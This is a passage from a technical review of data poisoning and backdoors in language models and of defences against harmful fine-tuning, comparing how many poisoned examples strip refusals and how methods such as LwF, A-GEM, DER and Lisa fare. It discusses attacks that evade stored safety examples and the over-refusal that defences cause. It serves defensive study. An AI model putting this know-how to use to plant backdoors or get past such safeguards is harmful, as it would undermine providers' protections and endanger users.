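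A second backdoor made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed its pretraining from a halfway point with between 0.1% and 5% of the examples poisoned. The number of poisoned examples seen so far again predicted success much better than the poisoning rate did. However, the model needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into the same batch. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of update steps on poisoned data, and a dense batch puts many examples into a single step.

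Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern continues in larger models or for harder behaviours such as getting past safety guardrails. The figure of 250 also counts only the documents that reach the final training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that developers discard and rewrite much of what they collect from the web, so an attacker would have to plant poison on many more than 250 pages.

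### The same test in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments are closer to the problem a fine-tuning service faces, because in these the backdoor did remove refusals. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse those that didn't. Each dataset combined harmless instructions with equal numbers of triggered harmful requests, paired with answers, and untriggered ones, paired with refusals. They made one pass over the data and repeated each condition five times.

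The number of poisoned examples again decided the result, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The researchers fitted a formula to the Llama results, in which *N* is the size of the whole dataset:

$$\mathrm{ASR} \approx 0.86 \times N^{-0.86^{N_h}}$$

By this formula, reaching an ASR of 50% takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 (a poison ratio of 1.7%) and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000 (0.02%). Souly and colleagues note that other formulas could fit about as well, so they warn against using this one far outside the range they tested.

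They found the same pattern when they tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's service. Removing its refusals took more poisoned examples than with Llama, and since OpenAI does not publish its training method, they could not say why. They also gave GPT-3.5 the language-switching backdoor, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes the ASR passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. (For the largest size, most conditions had only a single run, because of the cost.)

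The training settings mattered much more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering the learning rate sixteenfold, from the highest value tested to the lowest, raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an ASR of 80% from 20 to 90. A provider would need to repeat the test under its own settings before treating any of these counts as a safe limit for its service.

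In one of their checks on general ability, the original Llama model scored 95% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. A version fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples scored 50%, and a version with 100 poisoned examples among its 1,000 scored 75%. Anyone who assumed that the poisoned model would score lower would have rejected the clean one. The check covered one model of each kind and 100 questions, and part of the drop occurred because models no longer answered with a letter, as the test required.

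### Clean training after the poison

All these fine-tuning results come from data in which clean and poisoned examples were shuffled together. The order of the examples also affects the outcome, even when the number of each kind stays the same. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the beginning of Llama's training, the harmless examples that followed weakened the backdoor. After 100,000 of them, the ASR was close to zero, however many poisoned examples had come first.

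In Pythia, continued pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor more slowly. Three ways of mixing in the poison all raised the attack success rate (ASR) to nearly 100% at first, but it then fell at different speeds, and the researchers could not find a rule that explained the differences.

Examples aimed at the planted behaviour worked faster. Two GPT-3.5 models had learned the language-switching backdoor from datasets of 10,000 examples, of which 90 and 180 were poisoned. The team trained both models further on German questions with English answers, and about a hundred of these brought the ASR below 30%, though not to zero. The team could choose these examples because it knew which backdoor it had planted. A provider can guess that an attacker wants to remove refusals and train against that, but it has no similar way to guess what a backdoor with another purpose does.

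### Replications and challenges in 2026

Pallakonda and colleagues repeated the comparison with their credential-stealing agent. In 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and benign ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if its ASR reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that threshold, and 750 were not enough even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples upwards. They conclude that the number of poisoned examples determines whether a backdoor is installed and that a larger clean dataset gives no protection.

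The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. No run had more than 3,181 benign examples, so poisoned examples made up at least 24% of any run that had 1,000 of them. The experiment therefore included no run with a sufficient number of poisoned examples at a low share, where dilution would show if it worked. Souly and colleagues did test this, over a hundredfold range of clean data. Pallakonda's team also report that success follows no steady trend when they group the runs by share, though it rises from 0 of 18 runs in the lowest group to 4 of 4 in the highest, with one dip in between. Number and share rose together across much of their grid, so this grouping can't separate their effects, and the failure at 49% is stronger evidence.

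Their threshold of 750 examples is also far above the few dozen that were enough for Llama and GPT-3.5. The model, training method and planted behaviour all differed, and the researchers claim their result only for one model size and one kind of attack.

In November, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) reported in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. They trained the Qwen3-8B model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a certain name appeared. These examples alone had no effect. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind of task, without the name, the model answered in German on 72.0% of prompts containing the name and on none of the prompts without it. The same number of updates on the poisoned examples alone still gave 0%, so the extra training was not the cause.

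With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect rose from zero with no poison to a peak of 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, then fell back to zero when all of them were. Reducing the poisoned share from 100% to 30% therefore increased the harm.

Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that in a purely poisoned dataset, the task and the trigger always occur together. The model can link the planted behaviour to either, and it tends to choose the task, which is the more prominent of the two. A chat prompt with the trigger but a different task then has no effect. Clean examples of the same task show the model that the task alone does not call for the behaviour, so it links the behaviour to the trigger instead. They put this into a small regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

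$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean ones match the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same task). The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the values Clarke's team chose for illustration, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

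However much clean data there is, the formula caps *L* at $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which is small when the number of poisoned examples, $n_p$, is small. In the experiment, Qwen needed about 500 poisoned examples even alongside 100,000 clean ones. The formula also predicts that poisoned examples never work without clean data, but a smaller Google model, Gemma-3-4B, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples alone.

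These results can be reconciled with Souly's. Clean examples strengthened the backdoor only when they contrasted with the poison, and replacing all of them with general instructions from Alpaca brought the German answers back to 0%. In Souly's fine-tuning experiments, the contrasting examples were harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, and their number always matched the number of poisoned examples. Only the ordinary instructions grew to 100,000, and according to Clarke's account, these should make little difference either way.

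In other experiments, clean data did weaken the poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden preference instead of a triggered behaviour and found that the share of poisoned examples mattered. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, both 40%. Clarke and colleagues list two older cases. In one, a backdoor planted through human preference ratings failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned. In the other, a hidden preference almost disappeared once a quarter of the data came from a model without it.

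Studies of poisoning with no particular target also usually vary the poisoned share of the data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a controlled fraction of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of that fraction, and the exponent changed with model size and training length.

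Theory does not yet settle whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data. Seddik and Seddik calculate how far a trigger must stand out from ordinary inputs, which they call its strength, for an attack to succeed at a given share. If the share falls a hundredfold, an attack on a model that only adjusts the weights on fixed features needs a trigger ten times as strong. An attack on a model that learns new features, as modern networks do, needs a trigger only about three times as strong. They consider this consistent with Souly's near-constant numbers of poisoned examples, and it does make those numbers easier to explain. But their calculation assumes unlimited data and has no variable for the number of poisoned examples, so it can't show that success depends on that number.

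The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters comes from Souly's and Pallakonda's experiments, which both used triggers. Many tests of fine-tuning defences use harmful examples without a trigger. Benign examples could matter more in those attacks, because nothing separates the situations in which the model should refuse from those in which it should comply, and a customer's file may contain refusals that directly counteract the poison. Until somebody varies the numbers of both harmful and benign examples for this kind of attack, a provider has no good reason to assume that a low poison ratio is safe. In a file of 100,000 examples, a *p* of 0.1% still means 100 harmful ones, ten times as many as Qi and colleagues needed to remove most of GPT-3.5's refusals when they used harmful examples alone.

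## Why protection against drift may not stop an attacker

Benign drift and deliberate poisoning both end with a model that has stopped refusing. A provider that finds a defence against drift might therefore expect it to stop an attacker too. There is a fairly simple argument against relying on this:

1. Each drift defence works only under some condition, usually that the customer's data conflicts with safe behaviour by accident and not very much.
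2. An attacker chooses the data, and can choose data that breaks the condition.
3. Tests on harmless data leave the condition intact, so they can't show what happens when it fails.

If all three steps are right, success against drift is not evidence of success against poisoning. A defence with a fatal weakness would pass the drift test just as easily as one without it. Some drift defences may still work very well against poison, but a provider can't tell which ones from a drift test. (Failure is more informative. A defence that can't cope with harmless data is a poor bet once somebody adds harmful data to it.)

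*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the conflict directly, as the cosine of the angle between the gradient of the customer's data and the gradient of a set of safety examples. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exactly opposed.

| Harmful share of the customer's data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
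| Cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

With harmless data the two gradients were nearly unrelated, and their opposition grew steadily with the share of harmful examples. A cosine of −0.16 is substantial in a space with millions of dimensions, where two random directions have a cosine very close to zero. A team that tests its defence only on harmless data covers only the case in the first column, where the gradients barely conflict.

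Alssum and colleagues ran the same defences on clean and poisoned versions of the same data, which is the comparison needed to see whether this matters in practice. They tested several methods from continual learning, the study of how to train one model on a series of tasks without it forgetting the earlier ones.

### Holding the weights or the outputs in place

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) comes from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to the earlier task, which here is safety:

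$$L_{\text{EWC}}(\theta) = L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - a_i)^2$$

$L_{\text{user}}$ is the ordinary loss on the customer's data, $a_i$ is the value of weight *i* in the aligned model, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. $F_i$, the Fisher information, estimates how sharply the safety loss rises when weight *i* changes. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

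EWC depends on the new task having a good solution close to the old weights. The reasoning was that a large network has many settings of its weights that perform equally well, so one that suits the new task probably lies nearby. This was plausible in the original tests, in which a network learned to read handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently for each task, or learned one Atari game after another. Learning a second game doesn't require playing the first one badly. But a harmful example trains the model to comply with the kind of request it has learned to refuse. Any weights that make the harmful answer likely are unsafe, however close they are to the aligned ones.

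The springs can still slow an attack down. Imagine a single weight with importance *F*, and let the customer's data pull on it with a constant force *g*. The weight stops where the spring balances the pull, at a distance of *g*/(λ*F*), and the safety loss there has risen by about

$$\frac{1}{2}F\left(\frac{g}{\lambda F}\right)^2 = \frac{g^2}{2\lambda^2 F}$$

Poisoned examples that pull on the model's weights ten times as hard as harmless data therefore do a hundred times the damage. If a provider sets the penalty strength λ by testing harmless data, the penalty may be too weak to stop an attack. The provider can raise λ, but a stronger penalty also makes it harder for the model to learn the customer's own task.

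A second difficulty is that EWC measures the importance of each weight only once, before the new training starts. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, suspect that such measurements become unreliable as training continues, and give this as a reason for EWC's poor results in their image tests.

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) lets the weights move and constrains what the model computes with them. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, designed it for image classifiers whose original training images were no longer available. They recorded the old network's responses to the new images, then trained the network to keep those responses while it learned the new labels. Alssum and colleagues apply the same idea to the model's last hidden state *h*(*x*), the internal vector from which it computes the next token:

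$$L_{\text{LwF}}(\theta) = L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{user}} \left\| h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{safe}}(x) \right\|^2$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over the customer's own prompts, and β sets the strength of the constraint. If the file contains only maths problems, training never compares the two models on a harmful request. LwF then preserves refusals only if keeping the model's behaviour steady on maths also keeps it steady on requests for malware. Li and Hoiem saw the same weakness in their own setting, where the new images might not represent the old task's subject matter well, but the method still worked well for them.

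When the fine-tuning file contains harmful requests, LwF's second term applies to them too. It pulls the model back towards its original refusals, while the first term pulls it towards the harmful answers. The attacker's own examples therefore give LwF harmful requests on which to preserve refusals. Both pulls grow in proportion as the poison ratio rises, and which one is stronger depends on β and the length of training. Clean data doesn't produce this conflict, so a provider that sets β on clean data is guessing what value will work against poisoning.

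### Using stored safety examples

The other two methods keep a small store of safety examples and use it throughout training. A-GEM (Averaged Gradient Episodic Memory), which Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, introduced, uses the store to correct the direction of each update. It computes the customer's gradient $g$ and the gradient $s$ of a random batch of stored safety examples. If their dot product is negative, lowering the customer's loss would raise the safety loss, and A-GEM removes the part of $g$ responsible:

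$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g \cdot s}{s \cdot s}\, s$$

Take a model with only two weights, a user gradient of (3, −1) and a safety gradient of (0, 2). Their dot product is 3 × 0 + (−1) × 2 = −2. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a step of size η would lower the customer's loss but raise the safety loss by about 2η. The safety gradient's dot product with itself is 4, which gives

$$\tilde g = (3, -1) - \frac{-2}{4}(0, 2) = (3, -1) + (0, 1) = (3, 0)$$

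The corrected gradient has a dot product of zero with the safety gradient. The model keeps learning the customer's task through the first weight, and the second weight does not change.

This protection is weaker than it looks, partly because it applies only to the average loss over the stored examples. Suppose the safety gradient of (0, 2) is the average of two kinds of stored example, with gradients of (−2, 2) for refusing malware requests and (2, 2) for refusing fraud requests. A descent step using the gradient (3, 0) raises the malware loss by about 6η and lowers the fraud loss by the same amount. The average loss barely changes, but the model gets worse at refusing malware requests. GEM, an older and slower method, keeps a separate constraint for each earlier task, and Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge that it protects better against the worst case.

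A-GEM tries to stop the safety loss from rising, but its projection also does not bring the loss back down once it has risen. The calculation is exact only for very small steps and for the safety examples in the current batch, so each real update raises the loss slightly. A-GEM therefore works only if conflicts are mild or scattered, which keeps the total increase small. An attacker's examples oppose safety at almost every step, so the increases accumulate.

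Dark Experience Replay (DER), from Buzzega and colleagues, does push back. Its store holds prompts together with the aligned model's logits *z*, the raw scores that the model gave to every possible next token. During fine-tuning, DER penalises any departure from those scores:

$$L_{\text{DER}}(\theta) = L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,z) \sim \text{store}} \left\| f_\theta(x) - z \right\|^2$$

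Here $f_\theta(x)$ denotes the current model's logits. The formula is much like LwF's, but it averages over stored safety prompts instead of the customer's prompts, so it acts directly on refusals whatever the customer uploads. The penalty grows with the square of the departure, so DER corrects the model more strongly the further it strays on a stored prompt.

DER works only if the stored prompts resemble the requests the provider cares about. Alssum and colleagues stored one prompt for every 20 examples in the customer's data, or 250 prompts for a file of 5,000 examples. If an attacker teaches the model to comply only in a situation that the stored prompts don't cover, the penalty can stay close to zero while the model becomes unsafe.

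### How Lisa works

Lisa is one of the established defences that Alssum and colleagues used for comparison. Its inventors, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, built it for poisoned data from the start. It alternates between two stages, each beginning from the weights $w$ that the last one produced:

$$\tilde w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w \; f(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\left\| w - w_t \right\|^2$$

$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w \; h(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\left\| w - \tilde w_{t+1} \right\|^2$$

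In the first stage, the model trains on safety examples, whose loss is *f*. In the second, it trains on the customer's data, whose loss is *h*. The term with ρ penalises the distance from the weights at the last switch. In practice each stage runs for a fixed number of steps and doesn't reach the exact minimum. By default, Lisa takes 100 steps on safety data for every 900 on the customer's.

Huang and colleagues added the distance penalty because alternation alone did little when they used few safety steps. In one test with a tenth of the data poisoned, undefended fine-tuning gave a harmful score of 51.6%. Alternating 500 safety steps with 500 steps on customer data reduced the score to 46.0%. With 100 safety steps and 900 customer steps, it was 48.4%, because the model drifted too far during each long stretch on customer data. Adding the penalty to the 100/900 split brought the score down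 to about 40%.

Lisa thus depends partly on the assumption that a model close to safe weights is itself safe. EWC relies on the same assumption but measures closeness differently. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested it by training a model on harmful examples while penalising its distance from the aligned weights. Between step 60 and step 600, the harmful score rose from 8% to 73%, although the distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88. The weights had moved to a place where the model complied, while staying roughly as far from the aligned weights as before. Unrestricted training on harmless film reviews moved the weights by more than 2, so judging by distance alone would have made the harmful model look like the safer of the two. Lisa also trains repeatedly on safety examples, which this experiment did not include, so the result undermines Lisa's reliance on distance but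 is little evidence about the effect of those examples.

Lisa's own early results give an odd illustration of how little a clean test can reveal. These are the harmful scores for Llama-2-7B on film-review data:

| Poison ratio | 0 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 34.6% | 49.1% | 51.6% | 52.5% | 53.6% |
| Lisa | 34.9% | 36.6% | 40.2% | 42.6% | 43.6% |

A model that Huang and colleagues trained only on safety examples still scored 34.0%, so the clean film reviews had caused almost no drift. Lisa therefore had nothing to prevent and appeared useless on that data. When the data contained poison, Lisa lowered the score by 10 to 12.5 points. A provider choosing defences by their results on this clean dataset would have rejected it.

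### From clean data to poisoned data

Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned their aligned Llama-2-7B on maths problems (GSM8K), film reviews (SST-2) and Python programming tasks. They trained a LoRA adapter for three passes over the data, first on clean data and then with a tenth of it replaced by harmful BeaverTails examples. They averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over three sets of harmful requests.

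| ASR, clean → 10% poisoned | GSM8K | SST-2 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 66.0% → 76.7% | 6.2% → 78.3% | 46.4% → 86.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% → 16.6% | 1.6% → 15.0% | 0.4% → 6.8% |
| DER | 0.5% → 2.3% | 0.7% → 5.9% | 0.5% → 1.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% → 2.7% | 2.1% → 2.1% | 4.3% → 4.3% |

A-GEM's results best support the argument. On clean data, its ASR was between 0.4% and 1.6%, too close to DER's to separate the two with confidence, and on the code task A-GEM's was slightly lower. On poisoned data, its ASR rose to between 6.8% and 16.6%, three to seven times as high as DER's on the same tasks. That is still far below the ASR without a defence, so A-GEM became much less effective but still gave some protection.

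The clean results also show that the third step of the argument is too strong. A-GEM changes ordinary fine-tuning only when the two gradients conflict. Since it cut the ASR on clean GSM8K from 66.0% to 0.9%, harmless maths problems must have conflicted with safety fairly often. Yi's team measured an average cosine of 0.02, but many individual batches could easily have had negative values. So harmless data does test A-GEM's projection, but with weaker and less persistent conflicts than an attacker would supply.

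Alssum and colleagues attribute A-GEM's decline to the known difficulty projection methods have when two objectives contradict each other. SafeGrad's results suggest that projection isn't the whole problem. SafeGrad applies the same projection as A-GEM, then adds the safety gradient to the result. In the two-weight example, (3, 0) becomes (3, 0) + (0, 2) = (3, 2), and a step lowers the safety loss by about 4η, where A-GEM would leave it unchanged. Across poison ratios from 5% to 25%, SafeGrad's harmful score stayed between 3.3% and 4.4%, compared with 34.9% to 54.1% for undefended training.

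SafeGrad computes its safety gradient by comparing the model being fine-tuned with the aligned model's full next-token probabilities, which carry more information than a written refusal. When Yi and colleagues used written refusals instead, the harmful score in a test with 20% poison was 11.7%, compared with 4.4% for the full version and 54.1% with no defence. Pushing the model back towards safety therefore seems to account for most of the improvement, though they did not test A-GEM.

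SST-2 is a particularly weak test of drift, because undefended fine-tuning on its clean film reviews gave an ASR of only 6.2%, so almost any method looks safe. EWC matched A-GEM's ASR of 1.6% on SST-2, but reached 44.8% on GSM8K. On the code task, EWC kept the ASR to 8.7%, but its accuracy fell to 8.5%, compared with 20.7% for the undefended model. In Huang's tests on SST-2, EWC had an accuracy of 45.2% with clean data and at most 13.9% with poison. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model had presumably stopped answering in the required form.

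Because of results like these, Alssum and colleagues dropped EWC before the poisoned experiments. They also dropped MagMax, which merges models after training by keeping the larger change to each weight, and Refresh Learning, which replays safety examples and adds a brief unlearning step before each update. Refresh Learning had the lowest ASR on clean data, at 0.2% or less on every task, but it lowered accuracy on SST-2 by eight points. Dropping methods early is a sensible way to save computing time, but it meant choosing which methods to test on poisoned data by their results on clean data. Lisa's early results show that these can be a poor guide to how well a method handles poisoned data.

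### Where Learning without Forgetting breaks down

By the figures for 10% poison, LwF looks like the best of the three continual learning methods overall. Alssum and colleagues then raised the poison ratio on GSM8K:

| ASR on GSM8K | Clean | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| LwF | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% |
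| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |

LwF gave almost complete protection when 10% of the examples were harmful, but very little at 20%. Alssum and colleagues suggest that it is hard to make a model imitate its earlier version on data very unlike what that version was trained on, and that harmful examples are an extreme case. They didn't test this explanation, and it's not obvious why it would lead to such a sudden drop. The drop could also depend on the number of harmful examples, which doubled from 500 to 1,000 because the file size was fixed at 5,000.

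The figures for 10% may themselves be wrong. LwF's ASR was the same with and without poison on all three tasks, to the decimal place, and so was its accuracy on GSM8K and SST-2. No other method's results repeat like this. Three exact matches could occur by chance, but a copying error seems more likely. The two sets of figures aren't complete duplicates, because accuracy on the code task differs slightly, at 18.9% and 18.3%.

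If there was a mistake, how much it matters depends on its direction. If somebody copied the poisoned figures into the clean results, LwF did resist 10% poison. The poison-ratio experiment gives 2.8% for clean GSM8K instead of 2.7%, which would fit this explanation. If somebody copied the clean figures into the poisoned results, LwF's performance at 10% is unknown, and its collapse may begin well below 20%. Either way, the results at the two higher ratios are separate, and they are enough to show that low drift did not guarantee resistance to poison.

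LwF also did worse when Alssum and colleagues tested it on other models with the default 10% of the data poisoned. On GSM8K, its attack success rate was 12.5% with Mistral-7B and 11.1% with Gemma-2B. Its accuracy with Mistral-7B was 36.6%, compared with 49.8% for the undefended model.

### The cost in refused requests

The low ASR of DER and Lisa came with much more over-refusal. Alssum and colleagues measured it on three collections of harmless look-alike requests, using the models they had trained on data with 10% poison:

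| Over-refusal | GSM8K | SST-2 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| LwF | 3.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| DER | 14.4% | 8.9% | 16.1% |
| Lisa | 18.0% | 8.5% | 23.5% |

The undefended model refuses almost no requests, harmful or harmless. Models trained with DER or Lisa refuse between one in twelve and one in four of these harmless requests. Alssum and colleagues think this happens because both methods keep training on safety data, which can make a model more sensitive to anything that resembles harm.

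It's hard to say how much of this the defences caused, because there is no figure for the aligned model before fine-tuning. That model may already have refused many of the same requests. If so, DER would have preserved an existing fault along with the other refusals, as one would expect from a method that copies the aligned model's outputs.

The examples DER stores might also contribute. Alssum and colleagues describe them as unsafe prompts with refusals, but half of the original alignment data was harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, with helpful answers. Replaying some of those too would be an obvious remedy to try.

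These refusals also complicate the comparison with LwF. At 10% poison, LwF seems to offer the same safety with far fewer false alarms, but this advantage comes from the results that may contain the copying error. If those results are correct, LwF would be the natural choice for a provider whose customers work near sensitive subjects.

### Whether DER and Lisa answer the argument

DER, a method from research on forgetting, is the most serious counterexample. It prevented drift and also resisted 1,500 harmful examples with only 250 stored safety prompts. Even 50 stored prompts kept its ASR at 3.5% when a tenth of the data was harmful. The test requests came from three datasets that had not supplied the poison, so DER was not simply blocking questions from the training data. With the other two models, its ASR was 7.1% and 4.0%.

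The poisoned experiment is good evidence that DER resists this kind of poisoning. But A-GEM looked about as good on clean data, so a provider that tested only on clean data would have had no reason to prefer DER. The two methods' formulas would have been a better guide than the clean results, since DER pulls the model back towards its old refusals and A-GEM only tries to prevent further damage.

Lisa is a weaker counterexample because it was designed and tested as a defence against poisoned data, not drift. Its results are also uneven. Alssum and colleagues report an ASR of 19.5% with Lisa on Mistral. On Gemma, Lisa held the ASR to 0.6% but cut accuracy from 30.4% to 21.0%.

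In Yi's experiments with film reviews and a newer Gemma model, the harmful score with Lisa rose from 13.1% to 44.5% as the poison ratio increased from 5% to 25%. With SafeInstr, a simpler defence that mixes safety examples into the customer's data, it rose from 3.1% to 37.5%. Yi's team trained for ten passes and used 100 safety examples, whereas Alssum's team trained for three passes and used 250 or more. At 25% poison, both scores kept rising during training, so some of Lisa's success in Alssum's shorter experiment may be due to training ending early. The same could be true of DER, which Yi's team did not test.

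The poison that Alssum and colleagues used was also about as simple as possible. Their harmful examples, which they describe as "vanilla", had no trigger and were not selected to get past a particular defence. Such data breaks LwF's and A-GEM's conditions simply by being harmful. It does little to break DER's condition, because plain harmful requests closely resemble those in DER's store.

Lu and colleagues tried a trigger. On harmful requests without it, the undefended model had a harmful score of 3.2% and the one trained with Lisa 2.1%, so both seemed safe. On requests with the trigger, the scores were 65.7% and 31.4%. Lisa still halved the damage, but a model that complies with nearly a third of triggered requests is hardly secure. (They also found Lisa much weaker against plain poison than Alssum's team had.)

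That test did not include DER, but the new defence that Lu and colleagues propose is closely related. It keeps the model's last hidden state on a few harmful prompts close to that of the aligned model, much as DER does with the logits. It scored 1.8% without the trigger and 4.7% with it. This is encouraging for DER, and it is evidence against the idea that a trigger always gets past a defence that relies on stored, ordinary harmful prompts. But the test covered only one kind of trigger, and Lu and colleagues designed it themselves.

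An adaptive attacker would be a harder test. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed fifteen recent defences against harmful fine-tuning and found that each assumes a limited attacker, such as one who makes only a short attack. They cite a long history of machine learning defences that withstood one fixed attack but failed when the attacker changed it slightly. Their own experiments concern models with released weights, which an attacker can train for as long as they like. All 72 of their attacks on defended models left the model more harmful than it had been at release.

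A hosted service controls the length of training, or at least can cap it, so that particular escalation is partly closed to a malicious customer. The choice of data is not. The attacker would look for harmful behaviour that the provider's stored examples don't represent, and a benchmark that draws its poison at random from BeaverTails does no such searching. DER's 4.8% is therefore an estimate for an attacker who isn't trying to defeat it. (There are adaptive tests of a different defence, PATCHER, which works before fine-tuning begins.)

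### Content filters leave drift untouched

Conversely, a defence against poisoning may do nothing about drift. The clearest case is a filter that removes harmful examples from the customer's file, which works only if the damage comes from examples that look harmful. In benign drift, no examples look harmful, so even a perfect filter would pass the whole file and the model would drift exactly as before. The filter would also pass the harmless requests that Wang and colleagues constructed, since neither the requests nor the answers contain anything harmful.

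The undefended results from Alssum and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a perfect filter could achieve. Removing every harmful example from the poisoned GSM8K file would leave 4,500 ordinary maths problems. Training on 5,000 ordinary problems gave an ASR of 66.0%, so the filter might lower the ASR from 76.7% to near that level. On SST-2, which consists of film reviews, the same filter could reduce it from 78.3% to around 6%. The poisoned examples therefore accounted for nearly all of the ASR on SST-2 but only a small part of it on GSM8K, where most came from the fine-tuning itself.

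A provider that filters its data therefore still needs a defence against drift, and it can't assume that a published one works. *Robust safety neuron tuning*, or RSN-Tune, looks for neurons that respond consistently to harmful requests, leaves out those that matter for general tasks, and trains the rest on refusals. It is meant to keep a model safe during harmless fine-tuning. *TamperBench* tested its own version of RSN-Tune on harmless data and found no evidence that it made the model safer. The original code gave no improvement either.

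## Strengthening the model before fine-tuning

RSN-Tune is an alignment-stage defence, in which the developer changes the alignment training and leaves the customer's later fine-tuning as it is. Most defences of this kind target poisoned data rather than drift. During alignment, the developer simulates how harmful training would affect the model and adjusts the original weights so that such training does less damage.

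This is a problem with two levels:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{safe}}\big(A(\theta)\big)$$

$A(\theta)$ is the weights an attacker gets by starting from $\theta$ and training on harmful data. $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on harmful prompts paired with refusals, so it is low when the model still refuses. The attacker solves the inner problem, and the developer solves the outer one by choosing a better starting point. The developer also has to keep the model useful, since otherwise a model that refuses everything would be a solution.

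Nobody can solve this exactly, because the developer doesn't know the attacker's data or settings, and working out how a small change in θ changes the result of a long attack requires second derivatives at every step. Each method therefore replaces $A(\theta)$ with something easier to compute.

### Vaccine and Booster

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, fine-tuned an aligned Llama-2-7B on film reviews mixed with harmful examples, and compared its hidden embeddings (the vectors that pass from layer to layer) before and after. On the alignment prompts, the embeddings moved further as the poison ratio rose. The researchers blamed this drift for the lost refusals and trained the model to tolerate it:

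$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L_{\text{safe}}(\theta; \epsilon)$$

Vaccine adds a shift ε to the embeddings at every layer, and ρ limits the shift's total size. One pass through the model finds the shift that raises the safety loss most, and a second computes the weight update with that shift applied. Vaccine needs no harmful answers because it simulates the presumed effect of an attack rather than the attack itself.

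Vaccine reduced the harmful score from 52.6% to 42.8% at a poison ratio of 5%, but only from 60.0% to 56.6% at 20%. The paper also lists a score of 43.8% for a Vaccine model that had apparently not been fine-tuned. Its refusals were already poor, so the attack could do little further damage to them.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate one step of the attack itself:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda \left[ L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - L_{\text{harm}}\!\left(\theta - \alpha \frac{\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)}{\|\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\|}\right) \right]$$

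$L_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on harmful prompts with compliant answers, α is the length of the simulated step, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The bracket measures how much the attacker gains from that step, which alignment is meant to reduce. If the step lowers the harmful loss from 4.0 to 3.2, the bracket is 0.8. So Booster slows the attacker down, but its formula doesn't require the model to keep refusing after the step.

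Nguyen and colleagues arrive at nearly the same update with a different aim. They want to put the model where the harmful loss is flat, so that harmful examples have small gradients when fine-tuning begins. But the loss is flat only near the aligned weights, and a long attack can move the weights out of that region.

Huang's team compared both methods with ordinary alignment, which is the undefended baseline here, using Llama-2-7B and 1,000 film-review examples:

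| Harmful score by poison ratio | 0 | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
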